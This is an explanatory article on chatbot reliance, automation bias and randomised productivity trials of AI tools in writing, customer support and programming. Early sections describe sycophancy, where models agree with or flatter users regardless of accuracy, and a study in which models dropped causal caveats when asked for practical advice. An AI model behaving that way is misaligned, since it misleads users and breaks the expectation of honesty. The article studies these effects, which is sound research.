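# How chatbots affect their users' autonomy, decisions and job performance

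## What does it mean for a chatbot to help or harm someone's judgement?

Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini are computer programs that answer requests in ordinary language. People use them to draft letters, summarise documents, check arguments and get advice on money, health or relationships. In September 2026 OpenAI said ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users. The number of distinct people is probably lower. According to Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users*, the counting method that OpenAI's researchers described in 2025 uses accounts and browser cookies, so it can count one person more than once.

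Each chatbot runs on a large language model, a statistical system that learns from enormous amounts of text to predict the next word or piece of a word. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, note that models trained on this simple objective can handle a wide range of problems. The models also produce hallucinations, which are false statements written as fluently as true ones.

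Training a program to predict text is not enough to make it helpful, so developers train it further. People read several answers to the same request and mark the one they prefer. A second model learns to predict those preferences as a score, and the developer adjusts the chatbot until its answers score higher. Much of a chatbot's usefulness comes from this stage, but raters' preferences can be flawed. Someone who already thinks a house is a good buy may prefer the answer that agrees, and if enough raters do this, answers that agree with the user score highly whether or not they are accurate. Researchers call the tendency to agree with or flatter the user sycophancy. Okumura (2026), in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, summarises a 2024 study by Sharma and colleagues, who observed sycophancy in several leading models and suggested that preferences of this kind explain part of it.

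### Three outcomes that can come apart

Suppose Ruth works for an insurance company and writes to clients whose claims the company has refused or reduced. Her manager marks the letters out of ten for accuracy and clarity, and for years she has averaged six. Then she starts drafting with a chatbot. She types in the facts and the decision, corrects the letter it writes and sends it. Her average rises to eight. This new average measures her assisted performance, which is how well she does the task while the chatbot is available.

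A year later the service goes down for a week and Ruth has to write the letters herself. They average five marks. She is slow to find an opening, and she forgets the paragraph about appeals, which the chatbot always included. Her unassisted performance, meaning how well she does the same task without the chatbot, has dropped by one mark, while her assisted performance rose by two.

Ruth's autonomy has not changed. Autonomy here means governing one's beliefs and choices by one's own reasons and values, though philosophers disagree about how much independence that requires. She still decides which claims deserve a second look, how frank to be about the company's mistakes and when to phone instead of writing, and she decides on the same grounds as before. If the drafts had come out colder than she thinks right, and after a few months she had stopped changing them, her marks might have stayed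 at eight while she acted against her own view of how to treat people. That would be one form of what Sharma and colleagues, in later work, call situational disempowerment.

The drop from six to five may also understate what Ruth lost, because she might have reached seven if she had spent the year writing her own letters. A fair test of unassisted performance therefore compares her with someone who practised without a chatbot, as well as with her earlier self. The loss matters more if she will often have to work alone, or if she needs the old skill to spot mistakes in the drafts.

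Colonoscopy provides a real case of this kind, though with a different sort of AI. Software can mark suspected adenomas (growths that may turn into cancer) on the live image. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of research on doctors and AI, reports a trial with 685 patients in which doctors found adenomas in 54.8% of patients with the software and 40.4% without it. It also reports a study of colonoscopies done without the software at four Polish centres, where the detection rate fell from 28.4% in the three months before the centres introduced the software to 22.4% in the three months after. Both results can be true, but they come from different doctors and patients, so subtracting one from the other does not give a net effect.

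### Reliance and its failures

Reliance means acting on a chatbot's output instead of one's own answer. Liu and colleagues distinguish this behaviour from trust, which is an attitude. Ruth may distrust the chatbot and still send its draft unread late on a Friday afternoon.

Relying on a chatbot can be sensible, but people can rely on it too much or too little. Over-reliance means accepting output that is wrong or that the user had good reason to check. Ruth over-relies if the chatbot's draft gives a client 30 days to appeal when the policy allows 60, and she sends it. She also over-relies if she knows that the chatbot often gets dates wrong and sends the letter without checking, even if the date happens to be right. Under-reliance is the opposite mistake. For example, the chatbot points out that Ruth's refusal rests on a clause missing from this client's policy, but she dismisses the warning,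 and the company has to reverse its decision a month later.

Experimenters usually measure only the simplest form of over-reliance. Liu and colleagues, who define it as accepting incorrect recommendations, gave 77 people three tasks to do with a chatbot and planted plausible errors in its answers. They then judged how far these errors had shaped each person's finished work. The scoring is fairly straightforward because the researchers know which statements are false. But the finished work does not show whether someone weighed the advice and misjudged it or simply pasted it in, so the team also logged clicks, scrolling and copying. Other researchers count accepting bad advice as over-reliance only if the person would have chosen better alone. The two definitions can give different counts for the same experiment, since some people who accept a planted error would have made a mistake of their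 own.

Cognitive offloading is the broader idea of giving a chosen part of a mental task to a tool while keeping control of the whole. People do this when they write a shopping list instead of memorising it. Ruth offloads the wording of her letters but still decides the claim herself. If she also adopted the chatbot's view of the claim and barely glanced at the file, she would be close to what the researchers Shaw and Nave call cognitive surrender.

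### Automation bias before chatbots

Psychologists were studying these failures long before chatbots existed. In the 1990s, as cockpits gained more computers, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and their colleagues investigated automation bias, their term for the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without checking it independently. They distinguished omission errors, in which a person misses a problem because the machine did not flag it, from commission errors, in which a person follows a machine's wrong instruction even though other information contradicts it.

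An experiment that Skitka describes in *Automation*, a report for NASA, shows both help and harm. Eighty students worked through simulated flights, using a joystick to keep a marker on a moving target while they watched a map and a set of gauges. Half of them also had an automated monitor that announced events and the button to press for each. The experimenters warned this group that the monitor could fail and that the gauges were always right. Over 100 events, the monitor was correct 88 times, silent six times and wrong six times.

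The students with the monitor did better overall, responding correctly to an average of 88.7 events, compared with 83.7 for the students without it, but their errors were concentrated where the monitor failed. On the six events where the monitor stayed silent, students with it missed an average of 2.44, while students without it missed 0.18. (The report's discussion gives the monitor group's accuracy on these events as 65%, but 2.44 misses out of six is 59%.) When the monitor gave wrong instructions, students followed an average of 3.92 out of six, and nearly a quarter of them followed all six even though the correct reading was on the same screen.

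So an aid can raise assisted performance and cause over-reliance at the same time, and an average score won't show the second effect. These students followed the aid when it was wrong even though they underrated it. On average they guessed that it announced about 81% of events, when the true figure was 94%.

In a follow-up with 144 students, Skitka tested several remedies. Adding a second crew member, instructing people to verify every directive and displaying the word "Verify" on the screen made no measurable difference. Explaining the two kinds of error beforehand reduced commission errors from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six, but omission errors did not change. In their 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that automation bias affects novices and experts, individuals and teams, and that training or instructions cannot prevent it. Skitka's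 results are consistent with this, since explaining the errors reduced only one kind and did not eliminate it. Parasuraman and Manzey's explanation centres on attention. People monitor a machine least well when other tasks compete for their attention.

A medical experiment that Sánchez reviews found similar results. In it, 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, which made the product seem credible, and then 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and less steeply, from 82.3% to 45.5%, among very experienced ones. These figures should not be applied to hospitals, because the researchers made up the suggestions, set the error rate far above that of systems in clinical use, and had readers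 rate images with no patient waiting on the result. The experiment shows that wrong suggestions can mislead even expert readers, but not how often this happens in practice.

Part of what researchers call automation bias may be a general tendency of uncertain people to follow advice, whether it comes from a machine or a person. Sánchez cites another experiment in which doctors received identical wrong advice, labelled as coming from either an AI system or a human expert. Their accuracy fell by a similar amount in both cases.

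### What a chatbot changes

A student in Skitka's experiment could check the monitor by glancing at a gauge. Checking a chatbot often takes far more work. Sánchez hypothesizes that when the output is a diagnosis with an argument attached, verifying it takes much the same reasoning as reaching a diagnosis unaided. If he is right, people will skip checks on chatbots because checking takes as much work as the task itself.

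Unlike a cockpit alarm, a chatbot also gives fluent reasons for its advice, and Okumura argues that this makes the advice more credible. But Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, observes that an explanation can be readable and persuasive without matching the model's underlying decision process. If Ruth asks why a letter cites clause 14 and gets back a sensible paragraph, she learns that there is a sensible case for clause 14, but perhaps nothing about why the clause is there. Sánchez found no study that had directly tested whether fluent language makes automation bias worse.

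Older aids also did one job, so a pilot could learn over the years where a particular warning system tended to fail. A chatbot answers questions about contract law, headaches and grammar in the same confident tone, and many users have no routine for checking answers in the field they are asking about.

Finally, a chatbot adapts to the person using it. Liu and colleagues list sycophancy among the features that invite over-reliance, along with a tendency to abandon answers when the user challenges them. Okumura's experiment shows how much the framing of a request can affect the answer. He gave four leading models of mid-2026 descriptions of workplace data that showed a correlation but no evidence of causation. The models held back from a causal conclusion in 91.7% to 100% of cases when the request called for academic scrutiny, but in only 6.7% to 18.3% when it called for practical advice on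 the same data. Okumura suspects that training for helpfulness is responsible, but he did not vary the training, so his results do not settle the cause. A model that leaves out caveats when someone asks for a recommendation may also partly be doing what the person asked.

In the same experiment, a one-line request to reconsider the judgement in terms of cause and effect restored the caution in 71.4% to 100% of cases. This is an advantage over a cockpit alarm, which can't reconsider its output when asked, but it only helps users who know there is something to ask.

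### How to read the studies

A randomised trial gives a chatbot to some people, chosen at random, and not to others. With enough people, the two groups will be alike on average in skill, motivation and everything else, so a difference in results can be attributed to the chatbot. The drawback is that the task is usually short and artificial. A trial also tests only one version of a chatbot, which developers may have replaced by the time the results appear.

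Field data come from real work over longer periods, but something other than the AI may also have changed. In the Polish colonoscopy study, which used field data, the drop of 6.0 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5, roughly the range of true effects compatible with the data. The interval excludes zero, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. A change in the mix of patients or a seasonal pattern could still explain the drop, so Sánchez treats the finding as an early signal.

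Surveys record what people believe about themselves, so although they are essential for studying attitudes, they are a risky way to study performance. In Skitka's study, students with the monitor responded correctly to more events than the other students, yet on the questionnaire both groups rated the task as equally difficult and reported the same effort.

Conversation logs show what people actually ask chatbots for, at a scale no laboratory can match. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded*, which draws on a 0.1% sample of users with recent accounts, reports that six months after signing up, people sent 50% more messages a day than at the start and had tried twice as many distinct tasks. This is good evidence of growing use, but it does not show whether the replies were right, whether anyone acted on them, or what those users could have done alone.

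Evidence of benefit can also be stronger than evidence of harm. In the medical studies that Sánchez reviews, the evidence of benefit comes from large trials and the evidence of harm from small or weaker studies. He points out that researchers usually design trials to be big enough to detect a benefit but seldom to detect a harm, so the imbalance may be due more to how the trials were designed than to the tools themselves.

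Because studies score people on different scales, researchers often convert results into standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely scores vary. Suppose that letter-writers at Ruth's company average six marks with an SD of one, so that about two thirds of them score between five and seven. An effect of 0.3 SD is then three tenths of a mark. If the scores follow a bell curve, it would lift a middling writer from the 50th percentile to about the 62nd. Pick one writer with the chatbot and one without it at random, and the one with it will have the higher score about 58 times in 100, where no effect would give 50. A manager comparing two employees would never notice, but across a thousand employees it could be worth having. (Ruth's own jump of two marks would be 2 SD, which is enormous; the example exaggerates for clarity.)

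The size of an SD also depends on who is in the study. In an office where everyone writes about equally well and the SD is only half a mark, the same three tenths of a mark would be 0.6 SD. An average gain of 0.3 SD could mean that everyone gained a little, or that half the staff gained 0.6 SD and the other half gained nothing.

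## How much more, and how much better, do people work with a chatbot?

People usually work faster, and sometimes better, with a language-model tool on short writing, programming and customer-support tasks. The time saved ranges from about 1% to more than half, depending on the task and on how much people use the tool, and inexperienced workers often gain the most. Most of this evidence comes from timestamps, counts of finished work, or grades and ratings from other people. Some researchers also asked workers how much the tool had helped.

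### Customer support

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied 5,172 customer-service agents who answered questions by text chat for a large company that sells business software. Most worked in the Philippines, and their customers were owners of small American businesses with problems such as payroll taxes or a lost login. Starting in late 2020, the company gave some agents a tool built on GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model. The tool processed each customer chat as it unfolded and suggested replies and technical documents, which the agent could send, edit or ignore. Agents did not have a conversation with the tool, as they would with ChatGPT.

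Agents on the same team got access to the tool at different times because only two people ran the introductory training and the company had capped its spending on the tool. The researchers compared the change in each agent's output after the tool arrived with the change over the same months among agents who did not have it yet. This removes the effects of lasting differences between agents and of anything that affected everybody, such as tax season. It is still weaker than a randomised trial because managers chose who went first. A pilot with about 50 agents did assign the tool at random and pointed to a similar effect, but the researchers had no data on its control group, so they compared the pilot's users with other agents.

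Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that, on average, agents with the tool resolved 0.30 more problems per hour, a 15% gain on the earlier average of 1.97. Nearly all of the gain came from speed. Chats, which had averaged 43 minutes, became 3.7 minutes shorter, and agents handled more of them at once. The share of problems they solved rose by only 1.3 percentage points, which could be chance. Customer satisfaction did not change, though customers asked for a manager almost a quarter less often.

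The gain varied widely with agents' experience. Agents in their first month resolved 0.7 more problems per hour with the tool. New agents who had it from the start resolved 2.5 problems per hour after two months, a rate that agents without it took eight to ten months to reach. Agents with more than a year's experience resolved no more problems per hour than before. They finished chats a little faster, but their resolution rates and customer satisfaction fell slightly.

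The researchers think this happens because the tool passes on the habits of the best agents. Its developer trained it on past conversations labelled by outcome, and gave extra weight to those of top performers. A good agent, for example, asks more questions before offering a fix and knows how to calm an angry customer. Few agents could write these habits down as rules, but a model can learn them from thousands of examples and suggest the right question to a beginner.

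Two findings fit this account. After the tool arrived, weaker agents changed their wording more than stronger ones did, and the two groups began to write more alike. Their similarity rose from 0.55 to 0.61 on a scale where 1 means identical in meaning. The researchers call this only suggestive, since the topics customers raised may have changed too. The tool also saved the most time on problems an agent had seldom met, shortening those chats by 15%, compared with 10% for the agent's most familiar problems.

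A later randomised trial, run with the Chinese online retailer Alibaba, found much smaller average gains (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Generative AI in Action*). In January and February 2024, Alibaba gave a suggestion tool to about half of 5,940 support agents, all with less than a year in the job. Agents with access identified the customer's problem 7.9% faster, but whole chats became only 1.1% shorter. Customers' ratings rose by 0.04 points on a five-point scale, and customers came back with the same problem as often as before.

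Low use explains part of this. Agents used a suggestion in only about a fifth of their chats, and the estimated effect of using suggestions is roughly four times the effect of having access to them. The work also left less room for improvement. The chats lasted about eight minutes. A better-worded message could please a customer, but company rules fixed which refunds and exchanges an agent could offer.

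### When the tool went down

On the morning of 10 September 2020, an engineer at the American tool's supplier ran a test that crashed the system, and agents received almost no suggestions. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used this and other large outages to see how agents worked without the tool. Agents' chats during outages were still about 15% to 25% shorter than before they had the tool. If they had come to depend on it, they should have slowed down to their old pace or below it, as Ruth did when she had to write her own letters. Agents who had used the tool for one month were barely faster during an outage than before they had it, while those who had used it for three months were clearly faster.

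Only agents who had followed many of the suggestions in their first month improved. Those who had often ignored the suggestions were no faster during outages, even after long access to the chatbot. Brynjolfsson and colleagues infer that people learn by trying a suggestion and seeing how the customer reacts. But the agents who eagerly followed suggestions might have improved quickly anyway.

This evidence is much weaker than the evidence for the 15% average gain. Outages were rare, so the estimates are noisy. The only measure is the length of the chat, and a short chat may leave the problem unsolved. When the tool was working, chats were only 10% to 15% shorter than before. Taken literally, this means agents who had the tool worked faster when it was down. More likely, the chats during outages happened to be easier, or the difference is noise. Still, any speed-up during outages would be surprising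 if the agents had lost much of their old ability.

A randomised trial with thousands of sales and support workers at a large technology company may provide a better test. In *AI Tool Use, Take-Up, and Learning*, Bloom and Moore (2026) plan to use it to examine whether gains arise because workers learn or because the less productive ones leave. The trial is registered to finish at the end of December 2026.

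### The first trials of writing and programming

Two early experiments shaped expectations of what chatbots could do, and both tested models that are now long out of date. In January and February 2023, Noy and Zhang gave 453 college-educated professionals two writing tasks each, such as a press release, a short report or a delicate email (*Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*). Everyone did the first task without ChatGPT. Before the second, a randomly chosen half signed up for ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, and 80% of them chose to use it. Experienced people from the same occupations graded the work without knowing who had used ChatGPT.

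In Noy and Zhang's experiment, the control group took 27 minutes on the second task. The group with ChatGPT took 11 minutes (40%) less, and its work scored 18% higher, or 0.45 SD. But the participants seem to have added little to the text. A third of the ChatGPT group said they had submitted the chatbot's first answer unedited. About half said they had edited it, but most of these were active for no more than two minutes after pasting it in. When graders marked ChatGPT's raw output, it scored as well as the work of the people who had used it.

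The tasks suited this way of working because they called for clear, generic prose and did not depend on exact facts or inside knowledge of a company, so participants lost nothing by not checking. For this reason, Noy and Zhang expected smaller gains in real jobs. In a survey two months later, 42% of the people who had been given ChatGPT in the experiment said they had used it at work in the past week, compared with 27% of the others. These self-reports do not show that their work improved.

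The first trial of GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant, took place in May and June 2022. Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, hired 95 freelance programmers to write a simple web server that passed 12 automatic tests, and paid them more the faster they finished. Programmers with Copilot took 71 minutes on average, 56% less than the 161 minutes taken by those without it. The 95% confidence interval for the reduction runs from 21% to 89%, partly because only 35 people in each group finished. The study did not assess the quality of the code beyond the tests, and most of the researchers worked for GitHub or its owner, Microsoft.

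The programmers who used Copilot estimated that it had raised their productivity by 35% on average, well below the measured effect. The control group, who had only watched a one-minute video about Copilot, gave the same average when asked how much it would have helped them. So the users' estimates may have reflected what people expected of such a tool more than what happened during the task.

### Software developers at three companies

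Building one small program for a bonus is unlike most programming jobs. In *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025) analysed three randomised trials of Copilot in ordinary work at Microsoft, the consulting firm Accenture and an unnamed large electronics manufacturer. The trials included 4,867 developers and ran between September 2022 and December 2023. Copilot then mainly completed code as the developer typed, so the results may not apply to the coding agents of 2026, which can write whole programs.

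The main measure was the number of pull requests, which are finished pieces of code that a developer submits for colleagues to review and add to the shared program. Developers who used Copilot completed 26% more of them per week, but this estimate is quite uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of about 6% to 46%. The estimates for each company were 27% at Microsoft, 18% at Accenture and 54% at the manufacturer, and only Microsoft's was statistically distinguishable from zero.

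The 26% applies to developers who took up Copilot because their company offered it to them. At Microsoft, only 8.5% of invited developers signed up in the first two weeks, and at all three companies about 30% to 40% never tried it. Before the control groups got access, offering Copilot had raised output by an estimated 5% at Microsoft and Accenture combined, though this increase could be due to chance. A manager deciding whether to buy licences would need both the 26% and the 5%, because the benefit to the company depends on how many employees use the tool.

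Accenture ran another trial but abandoned it after layoffs affected 42% of the participants. The data are poor, and the estimated 39% drop in pull requests is too noisy to mean much. Cui and colleagues left this trial out of their main result. Including it lowers the combined gain from 26% to 21%.

The evidence on code quality is mixed. At Microsoft, the share of reviewers who approved a submission rose by about 10% among Copilot users, while the other measures of quality did not clearly change. At Accenture, the share of compilations that succeeded fell by 17%. Developers there were compiling their code far more often, so they may have been accepting suggestions and then testing whether they worked. Working this way would not necessarily make the finished program worse, but it could offset some of the time saved.

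The gain at the three companies is much smaller than the one in the freelancers' trial, and the gap is wider than it looks from the two percentages. Someone who spends 56% less time on each task could do more than twice as many in a day, whereas the company developers completed about a quarter more. Cui and colleagues point out that Copilot helps with some programming tasks more than others, and developers spend only part of their time writing code.

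### Trials with newer models

Better models seem to make people faster, though the improvement is gradual. For *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2025) recruited more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers and assigned each of them either no AI or one of 13 language models of different ages and sizes. The tasks took about 26 minutes on average and included revising a financial report, analysing an experiment and preparing slides. Participants earned $15 for acceptable work and another $15 if an expert rated it at least five out of seven.

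Participants finished much faster with any of the models. Their base fee was fixed, so the time saved raised their base pay per minute from $0.69 to $1.24. Their average grade rose from 3.3 to 3.9, or about 0.34 SD. Each later year of model release was associated with participants taking 8% less time.

AI mostly helped with analysis and writing, where it raised total earnings, including bonuses, by $1.58 per minute. On tasks that required several steps in other software, such as building a project chart in a spreadsheet and emailing it, the gain was $0.34 per minute and could have been due to chance. But participants had only a text chat window, so a model that can operate the software might do better.

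Models trained with more computing power produced better work on their own, but people who used the more advanced models did not get better grades than people who used the older ones. Merali concludes that users get less out of a strong model because they settle for work that is good enough. The payment scheme may have encouraged this, since a grade of seven earned no more than a grade of five. But the average grade was below four, so many participants could still have earned a bonus by doing better work.

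In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026) report a trial they ran between September and November 2025 with GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from that year. They asked 1,174 adults in Argentina to answer an email from a fictional boss by working through several sources, diagnosing a business problem and proposing a solution. Access to the model raised the scores of less educated participants by 1.24 standard deviations and those of more educated participants by 0.83. These effects are very large, but participants did only one task, which took about 20 minutes, and everything they needed to solve it was on the screen.

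Even within one trial, the time saved can depend heavily on the task. *Does AI Save Time on Product Design?* (2026) tested whether designers and product managers worked faster with access to Figma Make, which turns written instructions into product designs. Access to the tool saved about 15 minutes, or 27%, over the whole set of tasks. Much of this saving came from one long task, and weighting the tasks equally reduces it to 20%. The estimated saving on the first task was 4.5% and was not statistically significant.

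### Why weaker workers often gain more

Suppose a chatbot writes letters worth eight marks out of ten, and everybody at Ruth's company sends its drafts unchanged. Ruth, who averages six on her own, gains two marks. A colleague who averages eight only saves time, and one who averages nine loses a mark. The differences between them disappear because all three are sending the chatbot's work.

In Noy and Zhang's experiment, participants who had scored badly on the first task became both faster and better with ChatGPT, while those who had scored well kept their grades and saved time. Grades on the first task also predicted grades on the second less well with ChatGPT. The correlation between them was 0.14, compared with 0.41 in the control group, where 0 would mean that the first grade did not predict the second at all and 1 that it predicted it perfectly.

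The same pattern appears in many other trials. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2024) reports an earlier experiment with 300 professional translators, in which gains were four times as large for lower-skilled workers as for higher-skilled ones. At Microsoft, Copilot raised the output of newer developers by 27% to 39%, depending on the measure, and that of longer-serving developers by 8% to 13%, although the data are too noisy to rule out chance. Cruces and colleagues list similar results for management consultants.

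The Argentine trial also shows why AI usually does not close the gap completely. The more educated group scored 0.55 SD higher without AI and 0.14 SD higher with it. Less educated participants benefited greatly from the model, but more educated ones used it somewhat more effectively, for example by writing more detailed requests. Immediately afterwards, everyone answered questions about the same problem without AI. Those who had used it earlier did no worse than those who had not, but the more educated group again scored higher, by 0.20 SD. AI had narrowed the difference in what people produced much more than the difference in what they could do alone.

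Strong workers can also do worse with a tool than without one. Ni and colleagues divided agents at Alibaba into fifths by their earlier customer ratings. They estimate that access to the tool raised the ratings of the lowest fifth by 0.81 points out of five and lowered those of the highest fifth by 0.28. The gain for the lowest fifth looks too large. Agents chosen for a bad month tend to do better the next month anyway, and the comparison with the control group should subtract this recovery. But the ratings of the weakest agents with the tool rose by 0.80 points in total, almost exactly the estimated effect, which would mean that similar agents without the tool did not recover at all. The estimate may therefore include some ordinary recovery, and the estimate for the highest fifth may similarly include some decline that would have happened without the tool.

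Ni and colleagues have other evidence that the best agents did worse, though. These agents' customers came back with the same problem slightly more often, by 0.9 percentage points. The researchers suspect that the tool disrupted the agents' routine. When top agents used it, they spent more time in other customers' chats and replied more slowly. Accepting bad suggestions does not seem to be the cause, since these agents used the tool less than anyone else and were about as selective. For the American company, Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that top agents may have settled for adequate suggested replies instead of writing better ones. Those agents followed more and more suggestions even though the quality of their chats had dipped.

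The pattern can reverse when the chatbot gives advice that the user has to choose from and act on. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues offered Kenyan business owners an assistant built on GPT-4. According to Columbia Business School, the 640 owners ran businesses such as farms, restaurants and internet cafés. The researchers found no clear average effect on revenue and profit. But owners whose businesses had been doing badly did nearly 10% worse with the assistant, while those who had been doing well may have done over 15% better.

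The two groups had asked similar questions and received similar advice, but they put different suggestions into practice. A chatbot may offer a struggling café owner ten reasonable ideas, only two of which suit her street and customers, and she needs business judgement to pick those two. A support agent needs less judgement, because the tool offers a reply that is nearly ready to send and the customer's next message soon shows whether it worked.

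Cruces and colleagues cite other cases in which stronger users gained more. One is a university debating competition, where speakers also have to select and adapt the AI's output. Another is an analysis of more than 160,000 software developers, in which the gains went mainly to experienced ones. This conflicts with the pattern at Microsoft, but the tools were not assigned at random in the analysis, and the developers may have been using them for different work. If newer tools produce larger pieces of code, more of the job will be judging whether the code is correct, and experienced developers should be better at that.

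## When does a chatbot make work worse, and do users notice?

In most of the trials described so far, the model could do much of the task by itself. When it can't, a chatbot may make the work worse. It can also slow the work down if writing requests and checking answers take longer than doing the job without it.

### A task beyond the model

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, published in a journal in 2026, reports a randomised trial that Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues ran in 2023 with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. Some consultants worked without AI, some had OpenAI's GPT-4, and some had GPT-4 and a brief overview of how to prompt it.

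One exercise was to develop a new product and plan its launch, which called for ideas, analysis and persuasive writing. GPT-4 was good at this. According to Harvard Business School's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026), consultants with the model completed 12.2% more of the subtasks, worked about 25% faster and produced work that graders rated about 32% higher. As in many of the earlier trials, weaker performers benefited most. Consultants in the lower half of an initial assessment improved by 31% and those in the upper half by 11%. (Neither figure reaches the 32% average, so they must come from a different comparison.)

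The researchers chose the other exercise to be too hard for GPT-4. In this brand strategy case, the consultants had to reconcile figures in a spreadsheet with subtle clues in interview notes. GPT-4 handled the figures correctly but missed the crucial clue. Without AI, 84.5% of consultants reached the right answer, compared with 70.6% of those who had GPT-4 and 60% of those who had both GPT-4 and the overview.

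Accounts of the trial often give this loss as 19%. Yao (2026), for example, writes in *When the Scaffold Stays On* that consultants with GPT-4 were "19% less likely" to solve the case. The loss was 19 percentage points. The two groups with GPT-4 averaged about 65% correct, compared with 84.5% for the group without it, which is a relative fall of about 23%. The share of wrong answers more than doubled, from 15.5% to about 35%.

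Most consultants without AI solved this case, so it was evidently within their abilities. Harvard Business School attributes the failures to consultants relying too heavily on the model's analysis and following it to the wrong conclusion. They had no obvious warning, because both exercises resembled their daily work, and two tasks that seem equally hard to a person can differ greatly in difficulty for a model. Dell'Acqua and colleagues call the uneven boundary between tasks a model can and can't do well the "jagged technological frontier". To find out which side the strategy case was on, a consultant would have had to go back to the interview notes and look for what the model had missed, which was most of the work the case required.

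Like the mammogram experiment, the trial does not show how often this happens in practice, because the researchers picked a case where they expected the model to fail.

The boundary has also moved a long way since 2023. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, observed in May 2026 that coding agents could complete some software projects that take people days or weeks. A current model might well solve the strategy case. But users still have to work out where the boundary is now, and their experience with older models can mislead them. Someone who remembers GPT-4 missing the clue may reject good advice from a newer model.

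### Who writes the first draft

A chatbot can also make work worse on a task it does reasonably well, if the user would have done it better. In an experiment that Yao summarises, Chen and Chan (2024) asked experts and non-experts to write advertisements. The experts' advertisements got worse when a language model drafted the text, while the non-experts' got better when the model instead gave feedback on their own drafts.

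One possible explanation is that people stay close to whatever text they start from. An expert given a competent but ordinary draft may polish it instead of writing something better from scratch. The slight fall in quality among the best customer-support agents could have a similar cause. A non-expert who gets feedback, by contrast, keeps her own idea and is told where it is weak.

Yao also describes a 2025 study by Hou and colleagues of design work. Using AI for brainstorming made everyone's designs more creative. Using it to carry out the design helped only novices, and it slowed experts down without making their work more creative.

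### Is the pair better than its better half?

These experiments compare people who have AI with people who don't. An employer might also want to know whether the person and the AI together do better than either would alone. In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone, and both together. On average, the pair did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39).

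This doesn't mean that the AI made people's work worse. Suppose Ruth's own letters score six marks, the chatbot's score eight, and those they write together score seven. Ruth's letters are better with the chatbot's help, but the company would have got even better ones by sending the chatbot's drafts unedited.

The losses were in tasks that involved making decisions. Results were significantly better in tasks that involved creating something, such as a text or an image. Adding the AI improved results where people alone outperformed it, but adding a person made results worse where the AI alone outperformed people. A likely reason is that people who know more than the AI can tell when to overrule it, while people who know less often overrule it when it is right.

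The consultants' strategy case doesn't fit this pattern. Consultants did well on it alone and the model got it wrong, yet those who used the model did worse than those who didn't. Perhaps being better than the AI at a task helps people overrule it only if they also have some sign that it has gone wrong. The pooled experiments were all published between January 2020 and June 2023, so few can have involved anything like a current chatbot.

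### Developers who thought they were faster

People also misjudge how long a job takes, though that is harder to get wrong than the quality of a strategy. In METR's first trial with software developers, Becker, Rush and colleagues recruited 16 programmers who worked on large, public software projects (*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, 2025). On average they had five years' experience with their project, which contained over a million lines of code.

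The developers listed real jobs that needed doing, such as fixing bugs or adding features, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. Each job was then randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. When AI was allowed, the developers could use any tool or none, and most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in chatbot, running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They completed 246 jobs, averaging two hours each, and were paid $150 an hour.

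Beforehand, the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. Jobs actually took 19% longer when AI was allowed (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%). Outside experts also wrongly predicted a saving, with economists expecting 39% and machine-learning researchers 38%.

Becker and colleagues reached the 19% figure by adjusting for the difficulty of the jobs. The raw difference was 34%, but the jobs done with AI happened to be somewhat harder, judging by the developers' own forecasts. Other ways of analysing the data also gave a slowdown.

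Screen recordings show that with AI, the developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing requests, waiting for answers and reviewing them. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most said they had to make major changes to its code. They lost more time on the kinds of task they knew best. After five years on a project, a developer knows many things that nobody has written down, and the AI had no access to that knowledge.

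They could usually tell a long job from a short one, as their forecasts for individual jobs correlated with the actual times at about 0.6. But they didn't notice the effect of AI, partly because nobody did the same job both with and without it, so they never saw the comparison they were asked to judge. Some also said that working with AI took less effort, which may have made the time seem shorter.

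Users can also underestimate the benefit, as the freelancers who tested GitHub Copilot in 2022 did. People's impressions therefore seem to be a poor guide to how much these tools help.

### METR's later results

Becker and colleagues warned from the start against applying the 19% slowdown to AI in general, though many people still cite it that way. They said that AI might well help on small or unfamiliar projects, and that better models might help even in the setting they studied. METR's next trial suggests they were right to be cautious.

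That trial began in August 2025 with newer tools, including agents that can work through a programming job by themselves. METR (2026) reported in February that ten developers from the first trial and 47 new ones had worked on more than 800 jobs. AI cut the time by an estimated 18% for the returning developers (with an interval from a 38% cut to a 9% increase) and 4% for the new ones (from a 15% cut to a 9% increase), but both intervals include zero.

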